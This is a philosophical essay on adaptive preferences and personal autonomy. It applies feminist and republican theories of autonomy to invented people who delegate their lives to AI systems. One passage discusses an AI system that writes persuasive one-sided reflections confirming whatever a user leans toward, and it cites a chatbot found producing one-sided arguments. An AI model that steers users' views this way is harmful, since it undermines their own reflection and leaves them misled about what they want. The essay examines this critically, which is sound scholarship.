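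Nussbaum later presented her list as something that people with different ideas of a good life could accept for political purposes. Terlazzo doubts that this fixes her account of adaptive preferences, and points out an unfair result. Suppose two women, one who went to school and one who never had the chance, both conclude after much thought that girls shouldn't go to school. On one reading of Nussbaum, only the first can count as an authority on her own good. The second would have to change her mind before her opinion counted, however long she reflected and however much her circumstances improved.

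Terlazzo would instead look for preferences that people would be very unlikely to want if they reflected on them in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's could still show what might be hindering that reflection. This gives a more modest reason to care whether Ben can still manage his money, since he may need that ability to find out whether he wants to manage it himself.

Begon considers the related complaint that calling people's preferences adaptive treats those people as irrational. H. E. Baber, who defends preference satisfaction as a measure of well-being, would avoid the problem by not discounting such preferences. Begon keeps the term but separates two meanings. An adaptive preference can be a poor guide to the person's own interests or to what people are entitled to. A kidnap victim who no longer wants to be free has a preference that is adaptive in both senses. A widow who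 eats last so that her children will grow up strong enough to support her may be acting rationally, but the government still can't learn from her preference how much food widows should have.

Begon decides whether a preference is a poor guide to entitlements by asking whether the person lacked the relevant capability when she formed it, not whether she values that capability. This avoids the circularity Begon sees in Nussbaum's method, in which people with reliable preferences help to settle the list of capabilities, but only those who favor the items on it count as reliable.

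Ana and Ben could both run their own affairs when they came to prefer not to. By Begon's test, their opinion that people can live well without doing so is legitimate evidence about what everyone is entitled to. It isn't decisive, because others who have had the same experience may disagree. Carla's opinion is harder to classify, since her company made it more difficult for her to choose while her preference was forming.

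Nussbaum herself answers the charge of disrespect with an example from Indian history. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, compared India under British rule to a country house in which Indians had come to think like good servants, hoping at most for promotion to the upper rooms. He included himself among them, and he saw recognizing this as a step toward independence. So telling people they have adapted need not be insulting, although they may find it easier to hear from someone who has done the same. Ben would probably accept things from a former delegator that he wouldn't accept from a philosopher.

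Khader argues that any change should come about through what she calls deliberative perfectionism. Outsiders who suspect that a preference is a harmful adaptation start with only a rough idea of flourishing. They then work out with the people concerned what flourishing means in their lives, whether the preference gets in the way, and what to do about it. If the preference is a rational response to bad options, the options should change, but the preference can stay. Khader admits that her approach has trouble with people who really don't want to flourish, because they and the outsiders may find no common ground.

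For Carla, the company could start by putting her options where she can find them and telling her why they were hard to find. She could then decide whether to use them. A friend might go through Ben's old records with him, help him pay his own bills for a few months, and leave the rest to him. Ben would have to do his own thinking when they talked, because if he asked his AI system what to say, his friend would learn very little about what he wanted.

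## Autonomy judged by how a preference was formed

Procedural theorists of autonomy try to avoid the charge of perfectionism that Nussbaum and Khader face. They judge autonomy by how a person relates to her preferences, whatever those preferences are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, this neutrality appeals to many feminists because it allows that a woman can be autonomous whether she chooses self-reliance or a life of caring for her family. By the same reasoning, someone could be autonomous while an AI system ran her affairs, as long as her wish for that arrangement was her own. Procedural theorists disagree about what makes a wish someone's own.

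### Wanting to have the wants one has

The current debate began in the 1970s with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who built their theories on the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire, and he calls wanting to act on a particular first-order desire a second-order volition. On this view, a person is autonomous when she acts on a desire she wants to act on. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it is not autonomous, and neither is a "wanton," Frankfurt's word for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

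Ana and Carla both pass, since each wants to delegate and is glad to be someone who does. Ben has thought about it so little that he might be a wanton about his own affairs. But if his friends pressed him, he would probably say he was happy not to be the sort of man who frets over insurance, and that would be enough for him to pass too.

Critics soon pointed out that if a first-order desire needs approval from a second-order one, the second presumably needs approval from a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that the series can stop when a person commits herself wholeheartedly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains this as a commitment made without reservation, when she feels no reason to go on deliberating. Ana meets this condition because she deliberated and finished. But someone who has lost interest in a question also feels no reason to go on deliberating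 about it, so a delegator meets the condition more easily the less she cares about control.

In Thomas Hill's example, the Deferential Wife moves to a new city for her husband's job, seldom forms interests of her own, and counts them as less important than his when she does. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems to have no mixed feelings about this, so on Frankfurt's theory she may well be autonomous.

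The theory has more trouble with a hypnotist who implants in a woman a desire to hand everything to an AI system, together with wholehearted approval of that desire. Her mind could then have the same structure as Ana's. Frankfurt holds that the cause of a desire doesn't matter, only whether the person identifies with it, so he has no grounds for treating the two women differently. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, raises a similar doubt about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose government conditions them to enjoy the lives it has planned for them. They too might approve of the desires they act on. Nobody hypnotized Carla, but her company made choosing tiresome, and that may have affected her opinion of delegating as well as her wish to do it.

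Dworkin saw the problem and added a condition he called procedural independence. A person's identification with her desires doesn't count if manipulation, coercion or unacceptable conditioning produced it. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes, the theory then needs an account of which influences are unacceptable. Most people would consider a hypnotist's influence unacceptable and a helpful friend's acceptable, but a company that hides a settings page is a less obvious case.

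### Christman's two tests

John Christman tried to give that account by looking at how a desire develops. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) describes a woman whose culture taught her that women should only ever be humble companions to their husbands. She then moves to a society full of opportunities. Her husband abuses her but says she can leave whenever she likes, and she wants to stay. Only her own desires hold her back. Christman considers her unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh those desires against reasonable alternatives as they formed.

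He counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the processes by which the desire developed.
2. She attended to those processes and did not resist them, or she would not have resisted if she had attended to them.
3. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it and nothing of the kind affected that choice.
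4. The judgments she makes in this reflection, and the desires she ends up with, are minimally rational.

"Minimally rational" rules out only glaring inconsistencies, so a person can meet that standard while holding false beliefs. Ben's claim that he never liked deciding would therefore pass the fourth condition even if it were untrue. Christman gave a stricter version in a companion paper from the same year, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. That version also rules out self-deception, so Ben would fail it if he had talked himself into the claim.

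Ana watched her preference develop and could have stopped it, so she passes. Whether Ben passes depends on how we describe what happened to him. He would have gone ahead if he had thought, "I'm handing over my bills because it's a busy month." He might have resisted if he had thought, "I'm starting on something that will leave me out of practice at running my life, and I won't mind." Both descriptions are true. Christman asks for a "relevantly full description," which favors the longer one, but Ben could hardly have known at the time that it was true.

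Carla fails more clearly. The company hid its methods from her, so she could not easily reflect on them, and she would probably have resisted if she had known what they were for.

Christman later changed the test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he says that a person might think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the way she turned out. He therefore asks about her attitude to the trait in light of its history, rather than her attitude to the history. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the full version that Christman published in 2009. The person must be competent to act on the value in question and generally able to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, in varied conditions, without distortion, and with an adequate description of how it arose. Christman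 defines being alienated from a value as feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life.

| | 1991 test | 2009 test |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reaction counts | The person's while the desire was forming | The person's now |
| What she would have to reject | The process | The value, given the process |
| What the test covers | Any desire | Basic values and commitments |

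Carla would have resisted the company's steering in her first month, but under the later test only her present reaction counts. She would fail if she read the company's files today and wanted nothing more to do with the system. If she didn't mind what she read, she could pass, even though the steering may be the reason she doesn't mind. More users would then count as autonomous if a company changed them more thoroughly, unless its influence counted as distorting their reflection. The 1991 test avoids this result, but it does worse with people who are glad of how their strict parents shaped them.

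Ben probably passes the later test, because alienation is a strong reaction. Christman describes it as feeling constricted by a trait, as if by an outside force, and wanting to be rid of it. Ben might feel only a little wistful. Quante objects that Christman says almost nothing about the many attitudes between wholehearted approval and deep rejection, and Ben's seems to be one of these.

### Norms that people absorb without resisting

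Paul Benson argued in 1991 that Christman's historical approach misses the effects of deeply ingrained norms. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in college and has many friends, yet regularly feels bad because she doesn't have "the right look." She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, makeup and body. She has learned to measure her worth by her appearance, and Benson doubts that she would have resisted learning this even if she had been aware of it at the time.

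Someone could come to delegate in the same way. Suppose a woman's colleagues all use AI agents and joke about people who still fill in their own forms. She gradually comes to think that people who do their own paperwork have bad priorities. If she noticed this change in her view, she would probably think she had become more sensible.

Christman's 2005 essay contains a partial answer. He counts education as a distorting factor, alongside drugs and torture, if it severely limits people's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. That would cover the woman whose culture taught her to be subservient, but it doesn't obviously cover Benson's student, who can find criticism of the beauty industry in her college library. Her education gave her the means to question the norm, and she still doesn't. Christman has reason to keep the list short, because hardly anyone would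 be autonomous about anything if ordinary social pressure counted as a distortion. But most people who delegate to AI will face that same ordinary pressure.

### Degrees of autonomy

Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers both treat autonomy as a matter of degree. For Friedman, a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants that she has endorsed on reflection and that express what she really cares about. The reflection needn't be conscious, and emotions can be part of it. So if Ben cares about his friends and his evenings, he may be acting autonomously even if he has never sat down to think about his arrangement.

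Friedman applies this even to a woman who stays with an abusive partner because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman says that coercion makes the woman's choice less likely to reflect her deeper concerns, but that the choice still can. If it does, it reaches the threshold for autonomy, though it is less autonomous than the choice of someone who rejects "autonomy-devaluing norms" altogether.

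Two people with identical AI systems could therefore differ in how autonomous they are. Ana delegates, but her yearly review shows that she still cares about having the last word. Someone who delegates because she thinks it is silly to want a say in one's own life may also reach the threshold, but she would be less autonomous than Ana. Carla might reach the threshold if ease really is what she cares about most. Friedman's warning about coercion seems to apply to steering as well, so we should be less confident that Carla's choice reflects her deeper concerns.

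Meyers thinks of autonomy as a set of skills for discovering what one is like, deciding what to become, and acting accordingly. She distinguishes local autonomy, the ability to decide what to do in a particular situation, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to make major life decisions, such as whether to become a mother or devote oneself to a career. A girl who learns to see marriage as her only sensible future may be very good at everyday decisions but have little programmatic autonomy.

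People who delegate often hope to give up the small decisions and keep the large ones. Ana manages this, since her yearly review is itself a large decision. Ben never made that decision, although he was able to make each of the small ones that took its place. Carla may still have the skills, but her company has narrowed the options she considers realistic, much as the girl's upbringing narrowed hers.

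If Tocqueville was right that small decisions are valuable practice, the hope may also fail for Ana. Someone who hasn't chosen even a holiday in ten years may have a poor idea of what she likes, and she would need to know that to choose a career.

### Choosing to have less autonomy later

Suppose Ana gets tired even of her yearly review. After months of thought, she signs a contract that puts an AI system in charge of her affairs for thirty years, with no way to cancel. Her wish to do this can pass all the tests, but it isn't clear whether she is autonomous during those thirty years.

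Friedman would accept the choice itself. The woman who stays with her partner may realize that she is risking her future autonomy and rank it below other things she values. Ana can do the same. Christman's third condition also allows a person to expose herself to things that inhibit reflection, if she chooses this autonomously.

Christman applies this idea even to a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave it. If someone then chained the door, he says, it would not affect the monk's freedom of action. He contrasts the monk with a slave who stops wanting to leave because of the chains, and who is no freer as a result. On this view, closing the bank branch does not reduce Ben's freedom if he autonomously stopped caring about the branch beforehand. It does reduce Ana's, because she still wants the branch as a backup. Richard Arneson disagrees. He thinks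 a contented slave is no freer than a miserable one, even if the contentment came from careful reflection.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. His reason was that we normally let people do as they choose out of respect for their liberty, and this man would be using his liberty to give it up for good. Mill and Friedman can both be right, because he is writing about what the law should enforce and she is writing about whether a choice is the person's own. A court could accept that Ana's choice was autonomous and still let her out of the contract in year five.

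Some philosophers go further and deny that a person is autonomous once others make her decisions, even if she freely agreed to it. Christman replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) that "autonomous" would then apply only to ways of life that a particular theorist found acceptable. That is a fair objection to calling Ana's decision nonautonomous, but it is less convincing about the years that follow. A person who freely takes a sleeping pill has made her own choice, but she is still asleep afterward. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (2023), defends procedural theories provided they consider the past, present and future circumstances of a choice, so the assessment would cover Ana's thirty years.

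Catholic religious orders let people give up much of the control over their lives, but only slowly. A new member spends at least a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows before she can take permanent ones. Ben had no such trial period. He signed nothing that a court could set aside, and he can cancel his system today, so Mill's argument doesn't directly apply to him.

### When people can no longer reflect well, or an AI does it for them

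All these theories rely on what a person thinks, or would think, when she considers her preference. Dworkin later required only that she be able to ask whether she identifies with her reasons for acting. Christman finds this too weak, because she might never use that ability and go on acting on traits she would reject if she used it. Ben could be such a person.

The ability to reflect critically may also fade. A woman who hasn't compared ways of living for a decade may say she is happy to keep delegating just to end the conversation quickly. If she has lost the general capacity for critical reflection, she isn't autonomous under the 2009 test, but an observer would hear the same answer from her as from Ana.

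Christman's solution is to consider what she would think if she reflected properly. Quante asks whose standards would govern that reflection. Her own may be part of the problem, since years of delegation helped to form them. If the standards come from outside, we no longer learn much about her. Using the standards she held before she delegated would only bring back the question of which preferences should count.

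Even people who are practiced at reflection understand themselves less accurately than they suppose. Christman cites psychological research showing that people take credit for their successes, blame their failures on circumstances, and often misidentify the causes of their own behavior. He also discusses Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, whose hero is in love with his cousin but persuades himself that he feels only friendly concern. Jude's jealousy is a better guide to what he wants than his reflections are. Someone who has handed his finances to an AI and says he is glad to be rid of them, but keeps opening his old spreadsheets, may also be mistaken about what he wants.

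Christman responds that people should speak for themselves in public life, even though they are often wrong about themselves, because letting them do so is part of respecting them. This is a good reason to accept Ben's answer when deciding how to treat him, but it isn't evidence that his answer is accurate.

An AI system could also do the reflecting. Suppose Carla asks hers whether she really wants to live this way. It writes a thoughtful page about her love of free time and her dislike of forms, and she agrees with every word. By Christman's standard, a factor distorts reflection if it guarantees a particular result. One could check for this by having her start from the opposite leaning. If the system would then write an equally persuasive page about her love of independence, she has learned almost nothing from either page. Conlon and Schwardmann found one-sided arguments even in an ordinary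 chatbot, which makes this a realistic worry.

AI could instead help, for example, by finding Ben's old messages about insurance and letting him decide how to interpret them. Meyers describes education programs for women in communities that practice genital cutting. One encouraged women to explore their own feelings about sexuality, and another had them imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Meyers values these programs for increasing the women's autonomy. They exercised the women's introspection and imagination, which a page of ready-made conclusions does not do.

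Quante proposes that we presume people are autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt, and then examine that reason. This would replace the search for a complete list of conditions. A person would not have to prove that she had reflected enough before others respected her wish to delegate. Carla's hidden settings would be a reason to look more closely, as would a delegator's inability to explain her choice without asking her system, but contentment alone would not.

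## Autonomy judged by relationships and by what is preferred

Many philosophers think procedural theories are too quick to count the Deferential Wife as autonomous. Thomas Hill, who introduced her in 1973, described a woman who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She isn't afraid of him, and she doesn't defer in return for concessions. She is happy and proud to serve him. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) recalls suggesting that such a person may lack self-respect because she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights. She may not know that she is anyone's equal, or she may know but care too little.

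A contented delegator may also let someone else pick her clothes, her guests and the city she lives in, but depending on others needn't be a problem in itself. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, retells Marilyn Friedman's example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to pursue his art. People admired him for living on his own terms, although his family's support had arguably helped make his career possible. Philosophers of relational autonomy start from the fact that everyone depends on others, and ask which relationships help people govern themselves and which hinder them.

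### Whose aims the deference serves

Hill's diagnosis of servility hardly fits Ben. The wife in Hill's example serves her husband's aims, whereas someone who delegates has his own aims served. A man isn't servile because a valet lays out his clothes. Ben also doesn't think his interests count for less than anyone else's.

Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* describes more exactly what the wife is doing. A person defers, in Garnett's sense, if she treats the mere fact that someone else wants something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. Similarly, a robber's victim hands over her money because the robber wants it, and she would have had just as much reason to stand on one leg if he had wanted that. The wife treats her husband's wishes this way without any threat, and Garnett concludes that she lets him rule her.

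Deferring to an expert is different, because it means following the expert's judgment rather than her wishes. Garnett imagines that his doctor recommends a medicine and leaves the room. He then sees an email on her screen showing that she has a grudge against him, wants the medicine to harm him, and thinks another would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take the other one. Ben would do much the same if he learned that his system had rated one insurer best for him but recommended another that paid the company a commission. He relies on the system's judgment and has no interest in pleasing the company.

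But a doctor's patient already wants to be well. If Ben asked his system what he should want from the next ten years and adopted whatever it proposed, he might have no aim of his own to judge the answer by. Garnett mentions a puzzle about two people who each want, above all, whatever the other wants, so each waits for the other and neither can ever form a wish.

Delegation can create a similar circle. Carla's system tries to give her what she wants, but when it asks what that is, she tells it to pick something she would like. The choice then has to come from something else, such as a default setting or a tendency the system acquired in training, and the company is responsible for both. Carla may therefore end up living by the company's priorities, much as the wife lives by her husband's, without ever caring what the company wanted.

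Some people only look deferential. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, expensive clothes and a conservative marriage, and who marries a man with the same tastes. She dresses and entertains as he wishes, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Ana likewise follows her system's suggestions only while they match what she already wants. Until it suggests something she doesn't want, an observer couldn't tell her from someone who would follow any suggestion it made.

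### Answering for one's choices

Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, offers a way to tell such people apart. On her view, a person governs herself if she holds herself answerable for the commitments that guide her actions. A deeply deferential person may be able to give reasons for her commitments, but she doesn't feel that she owes them to anyone. She hears every challenge as addressed through her to someone else.

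On Westlund's account, autonomy doesn't depend on what a person is committed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her comparison of two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. Only one is prepared to respond to critics, even if they never convince her, and Westlund counts only that woman as autonomous.

Suppose Ben moves to a cheaper apartment across town because his system recommended it. When a friend asks why, he shows her the system's list of reasons. That alone doesn't make the decision any less his, since people often repeat what a doctor told them and still regard the decision as theirs. But as Garnett points out, a person can be good at citing reasons that don't motivate her, including reasons supplied by whoever she defers to. If Ben would have defended staying just as confidently on the system's recommendation, the reasons on the list don't explain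 why he moved.

His friend could raise an objection the list leaves out, for example that he will now live an hour from everyone he knows. If he holds himself answerable, he will feel he has to deal with it, even if he needs time to think. If he types it into the system and reads the reply aloud, he is treating it as a question for the system to answer.

Delegators can't be expected to answer for every detail of what the system does, just as nobody can for an accountant's work, but they can answer for their decision to rely on it. Ana can explain what she compared and what would change her mind. Ben's usual reply, that he never liked deciding, explains little. He could still pass Westlund's test, because she thinks it matters how a person would respond to challenges they haven't yet met. Most people have values that nobody has ever questioned, and she doesn't think they lack autonomy for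 that reason. She also expects some humility, so a delegator who couldn't imagine that the system was wrong would fail, even if he defended it fluently.

Carla may pass too, which is a weakness in the account. Westlund argues that when a person holds herself answerable for her commitments, she becomes able to review the obscure processes that shaped them. Carla can't review a process that her company has hidden. Westlund could reply that Carla governs herself even though the company wronged her by deceiving her, but it would be strange to say this of someone who is mistaken about why she lives as she does.

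### Feeling worthy to answer

Paul Benson thinks that answering for oneself also requires regarding oneself as competent and worthy to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main example is an excitable, imaginative woman whose physician husband treats her temperament as a sign of mental illness. She trusts him and the science of the day, so she comes to believe she is unstable. She can still reason well, but she no longer trusts herself to act on her own judgment, and Benson concludes that she has lost her autonomy.

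Most contented delegators have no such trouble. People who are used to being served seldom think poorly of themselves, and even the Deferential Wife takes pride in her role. Benson's condition applies more to people who have concluded that they aren't fit to judge how to live. In the study by Park, Arvi and colleagues, people who wrote essays with an AI model often lost confidence that they could finish alone, but that is a doubt about their ability to do a task. Ben may be sure he would choose the wrong insurance and just as sure that he is entitled to say what matters to him.

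Suppose that whenever Carla tried to make a financial choice herself, her system showed her how much her last three choices had cost her. Like the husband's diagnosis, this would come from a source she trusts, and she would have no obvious reason to resist it. But the figures might be correct. Carolyn McLeod also makes self-trust a condition of autonomy, but she requires that it be justified, so a person who overrates her own competence doesn't meet that condition. By that standard, Carla may be right to distrust herself about interest rates. The figures give her no reason to doubt that she can decide what the money is for, and a company that encouraged her to doubt this would be doing something close to what the husband did.

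Natalie Stoljar objects that a sense of worth is too easy to have to show that someone is autonomous. Because the student who spends heavily on her looks accepts the beauty industry's standards, she may feel entirely competent to answer for herself by them. Similarly, someone who delegates her affairs to AI and has learned to see effort as a sign of bad planning may defend her life with complete confidence.

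### Who controls the service

Marina Oshana disagrees with these accounts because she thinks a person's attitudes can't make up for a lack of power. On her view, an autonomous person must have actual power and authority over matters important to the direction of her life. A medieval serf's lord controlled his everyday affairs, so the serf lacked autonomy whether or not he approved of the arrangement. Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." Conversely, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison can be autonomous, because he can now run his own life.

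*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) reports another of Oshana's examples, in which two women become submissive housewives through the same psychological process but only one could leave. On Oshana's view, the one who could leave is more autonomous. People who are content to delegate their affairs to AI may differ in the same way, because companies keep much control over the services people use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT. Users attached to one of them, GPT-4o, protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

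| What the company does | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the price | Can leave within a week | Pays, or spends six months relearning | Pays, since she doesn't know she could choose for herself |
| Changes how the system makes decisions | May notice at her yearly review | Probably doesn't notice | Didn't notice when it happened |
| Ends the service | Loses a few evenings | Loses about $500 while relearning | Loses about the same as Ben |

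Suppose Ben pays $20 a month and, leaving aside the cost of switching, values having the system at that price exactly as much as running his own affairs. Taking them back would cost him the $500, so over two years the company could charge him almost $21 a month more before leaving saved him any money. If moving his records to a rival cost him only $60, the company could add no more than $2.50 a month. Ben's position therefore depends on his own skills and on whether he can move to another provider.

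Oshana's account applies only to important matters. A company that controlled just Ben's electricity contract would have little power over the direction of his life, but his actual system handles his money, his home and much of his work.

### The kindly master

By Philip Pettit's argument in *Republicanism* (1997), a company's power matters even if the company never uses it badly. Pettit imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave does as he pleases, but only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. The slave therefore has reason to watch the master's moods and keep him pleased. Pettit calls this condition domination and holds that freedom is the absence of it.

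In a 2011 essay, Pettit connected this argument to adapted wishes. Isaiah Berlin had held that a prisoner can't make himself free by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit agreed, and added that charming the guard into opening the door doesn't make the prisoner free either, since he still depends on the guard's goodwill. Contented delegators may be in both situations. Ben has stopped wanting to manage alone, and he relies on the company to keep treating him well. GPT-4o's users got their model back because OpenAI decided to listen to them.

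Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave has lost little freedom. A company that would lose thousands of customers by mistreating Ben is unlikely to do so, and on this view its power over him hardly matters. Pettit answers that a person's freedom shouldn't depend on someone else's good character. That is persuasive about the slave, whose master can punish him. But a software company can usually only stop helping, which is just an inconvenience to someone who can manage without it. The comparison with the slave becomes stronger once the bank has closed its branch and a customer can't pay rent without an agent.

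People also depend on electricity companies without living like serfs. Pettit can accept this, because he objects only to power that the people subject to it don't control. Regulators limit what an electricity company may charge and when it may cut someone off. Similar rules for AI services would reduce the AI company's domination of Ben without changing anything about him.

Such rules wouldn't help someone who takes all her aims from her AI system. She could run a freely available model on her own computer, where no company could alter it, withdraw it or raise its price, and still live by whatever it proposed. Garnett similarly points out that the Deferential Wife's husband might have no legal or social power to force her to do anything.

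### Wishes that rule themselves out

Strong substantive accounts judge the Deferential Wife's autonomy by what she wants. They hold that certain preferences, such as one for slavery or subservience, can't be autonomous, however the person came to have them. Susan Babbitt argues that the Deferential Wife would choose deference even if she reasoned well, had all the facts and vividly imagined the alternatives, because being inferior to men is part of how she understands herself. Babbitt thinks a life of autonomy is still in her objective interest, but that only something like a conversion would lead her to choose it.

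These accounts have an advantage over historical ones because nobody needs to see the company's files to apply them. But if Ana, Ben and Carla want the same thing, the accounts give no basis for distinguishing them. One could answer that they don't want quite the same thing. Ana wants an arrangement she can end, while Ben wants someone else to handle his affairs and hasn't thought about ending the arrangement. It is also unclear whether either wants to be subservient. Wanting someone to handle one's affairs is a wish to be served, though wanting someone to decide what one should live for is closer to a wish to be subservient.

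Garnett raises the more general difficulty that a country can govern itself badly, so it is unclear why a person with bad values should count as not governing herself at all. Defenders of that view can't answer that the bad values don't belong to her true self, because people vary so much that almost any value could be central to someone. Garnett thinks his own account of deference avoids the difficulty. Self-rule can mean simply that nobody else rules a person, and the wife lacks it because she lets her husband's will replace hers.

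Garnett accepts that she may have chosen this freely. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army and enlists during a war. The soldier then has to obey orders, but she is living the life she chose. Garnett calls such people "autonomously nonautonomous." This plausibly describes Ana during the thirty-year contract that she might sign after months of thought, although she would defer less than a soldier does if the system kept serving the aims she gave it.

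### The risk of justifying paternalism

Khader argues that feminists should reject accounts like Oshana's, which make good social conditions part of what autonomy is. Philosophers' intuitions about autonomy under oppression conflict, so she judges these accounts by what would happen if people used them. Feminists want a concept of autonomy both to describe a kind of character that helps people resist oppression and to limit paternalism. She thinks these accounts serve both purposes badly.

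Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of color, who straightens her hair and stays agreeable because clients and colleagues reward it. If autonomy requires the opportunities that bring success where she works, an autonomous Lydia would take them and reinforce the norms that burden her. If it requires a society of equals instead, she should act as though she lived in one, and her career would suffer.

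Ben would face a milder form of the second problem after the branch closed. If he acted as though he could still bank in person, he would miss the one-hour deadline for disputing a charge, and the branch would stay closed. Khader points out that norms usually change when many people act together, and seldom because one person ignores them.

Her worry about paternalism is more serious. People usually think that autonomy entitles someone to make her own decisions. If autonomy consists partly of good conditions, people in bad ones have a weaker claim to decide for themselves. A rich woman can replace her AI system with a human accountant, while a poor one may depend on whichever service is free. Oshana's account implies that the poor woman is less autonomous, and officials might then give less weight to her objections to their plans for protecting her.

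Khader adds that governments can often provide opportunities only by forcing people, as when compulsory vaccination gives everyone the chance to avoid rubella. The town could have kept its bank branch open by banning the AI agent. If having alternatives is part of autonomy, the ban might increase the autonomy of even those who preferred the agent, and it would be hard to explain what they had lost.

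Defenders have several replies:

- Oshana says that bad conditions reduce people's autonomy, and that a concept which records this does them no harm. Khader answers that philosophers can choose among reasonable concepts and should consider how people will use them. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve autonomy.
- Stoljar says that people need only the freedom to do otherwise, which is a reason to offer them options and not to push them into anything. Khader replies that if these options matter because of the life they make possible, it is odd to say that having them is enough.
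- Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into having opportunities, having the skills to govern oneself, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. A government could then add opportunities without pretending that this makes up for overriding someone's will. Khader wants to know why a person's will should take priority if all three are parts of autonomy.

Khader also gives an example to show that counting opportunities as autonomy has strange results. Sexism has kept a girl out of an advanced math class, but she ends up in it because she got the room number wrong. On this view, she would seem to have exercised her autonomy by accident. Westlund's view avoids these criticisms because being answerable is a disposition that a person can have even in bad conditions.

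Khader suggests it would be simpler to say that people in bad conditions lack opportunities. That works for the closed branch, but it doesn't quite capture what is wrong with the kindly master, whose slave may have plenty of opportunities but no security in any of them. Pettit calls this domination, a term that implies nothing about whether the slave can think for himself. A government that accepted Pettit's argument could require AI companies to hand over a customer's records on request and give six months' notice before ending a service. Nobody would have to decide whether Ben was autonomous, and the notice would give him about as long as he needs to relearn how to manage his money.

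## Whether a contented delegator is worse off

A person can lack autonomy and still live well. Garnett's soldier follows orders all day, yet she is living the life she always dreamed of. Even if Carla fails every test of autonomy, we would need a further argument to show that she is worse off.

Saying that Ben is worse off also requires a comparison. He could be worse off than Ana, than if he had kept paying his own bills, or than he would be if he took them back tomorrow. A man who has forgotten his school Spanish may wish he had kept it up and still be right not to spend the winter relearning it. Similarly, Ben may be worse off for having drifted into delegation even if he now has good reason to continue.

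### What each theory of well-being implies

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes theories that count whatever preferences people happen to have from those that count only the preferences people could form with accurate information and careful judgment. With hedonism and objective-list theories, this gives four views of whether Ana, Ben and Carla have lost anything by not staying in charge.

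| Theory | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, if she enjoys life as much | No, if he enjoys life as much | No, if she enjoys life as much |
| Actual desires | No | No, by what he wants now | Yes, if she wants companies not to manipulate her |
| Informed desires | No | Perhaps, compared with never having drifted | Yes, if she would choose for herself once she knew |
| Objective list that includes autonomy | A little, or nothing | Yes | Yes |

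The people in the invented cases are equally content. If that means they enjoy their lives equally, a hedonist must conclude that Ben and Carla are as well off as Ana. Delegating could still have made any of them worse off, but only if running their own affairs would have been more enjoyable overall, counting the hours on hold with insurers.

A hedonist also can't prefer real control to a convincing imitation. New York's crosswalk buttons were often imitations. In 2004 the *New York Times* reported that more than 2,500 of the city's 3,250 did nothing. If Carla's company added a page of settings that changed nothing, a hedonist would have to say they were as good for her as real ones, provided she enjoyed adjusting them just as much. Robert Nozick made a similar objection in 1974, when he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Most people say they wouldn't plug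 in, which suggests that they want to actually do things as well as have the experience of doing them.

Desire theories avoid this result because a desire can go unfulfilled without the person noticing. Fumagalli explains that on these theories it matters whether the thing someone prefers happens, not whether she feels satisfied when it does. Ana and Ben want their affairs handled for them, and they have that. Carla wants that too, but like most people she probably also wants the companies she pays not to manipulate her. One of them has, so she lacks something she wants even though she feels fine.

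We can therefore use the theory to identify a loss in Carla's life without correcting any of her desires. Similarly, Lemaire (2020) argues in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* that it is a mistake to erase people's adaptive attitudes or replace them with the ones they would have under ideal conditions. He thinks a theory based on their actual attitudes can still explain why their well-being depends on more than fulfilling the adaptive ones.

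Fumagalli favors judging a person's good by her informed preferences, because people often want things only because they are mistaken. He rejects the more demanding view that her good depends on what she would prefer with complete information and unlimited mental powers. One criticism is that someone with those advantages would be so unlike her that their preferences would have little bearing on her good.

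Ana already has the information she needs. Carla would need to learn about the hidden settings and why the company hid them. If she then wanted to choose for herself, an informed-desire theorist would say that delegating had not been good for her. If she did not mind, the theorist would find it hard to object.

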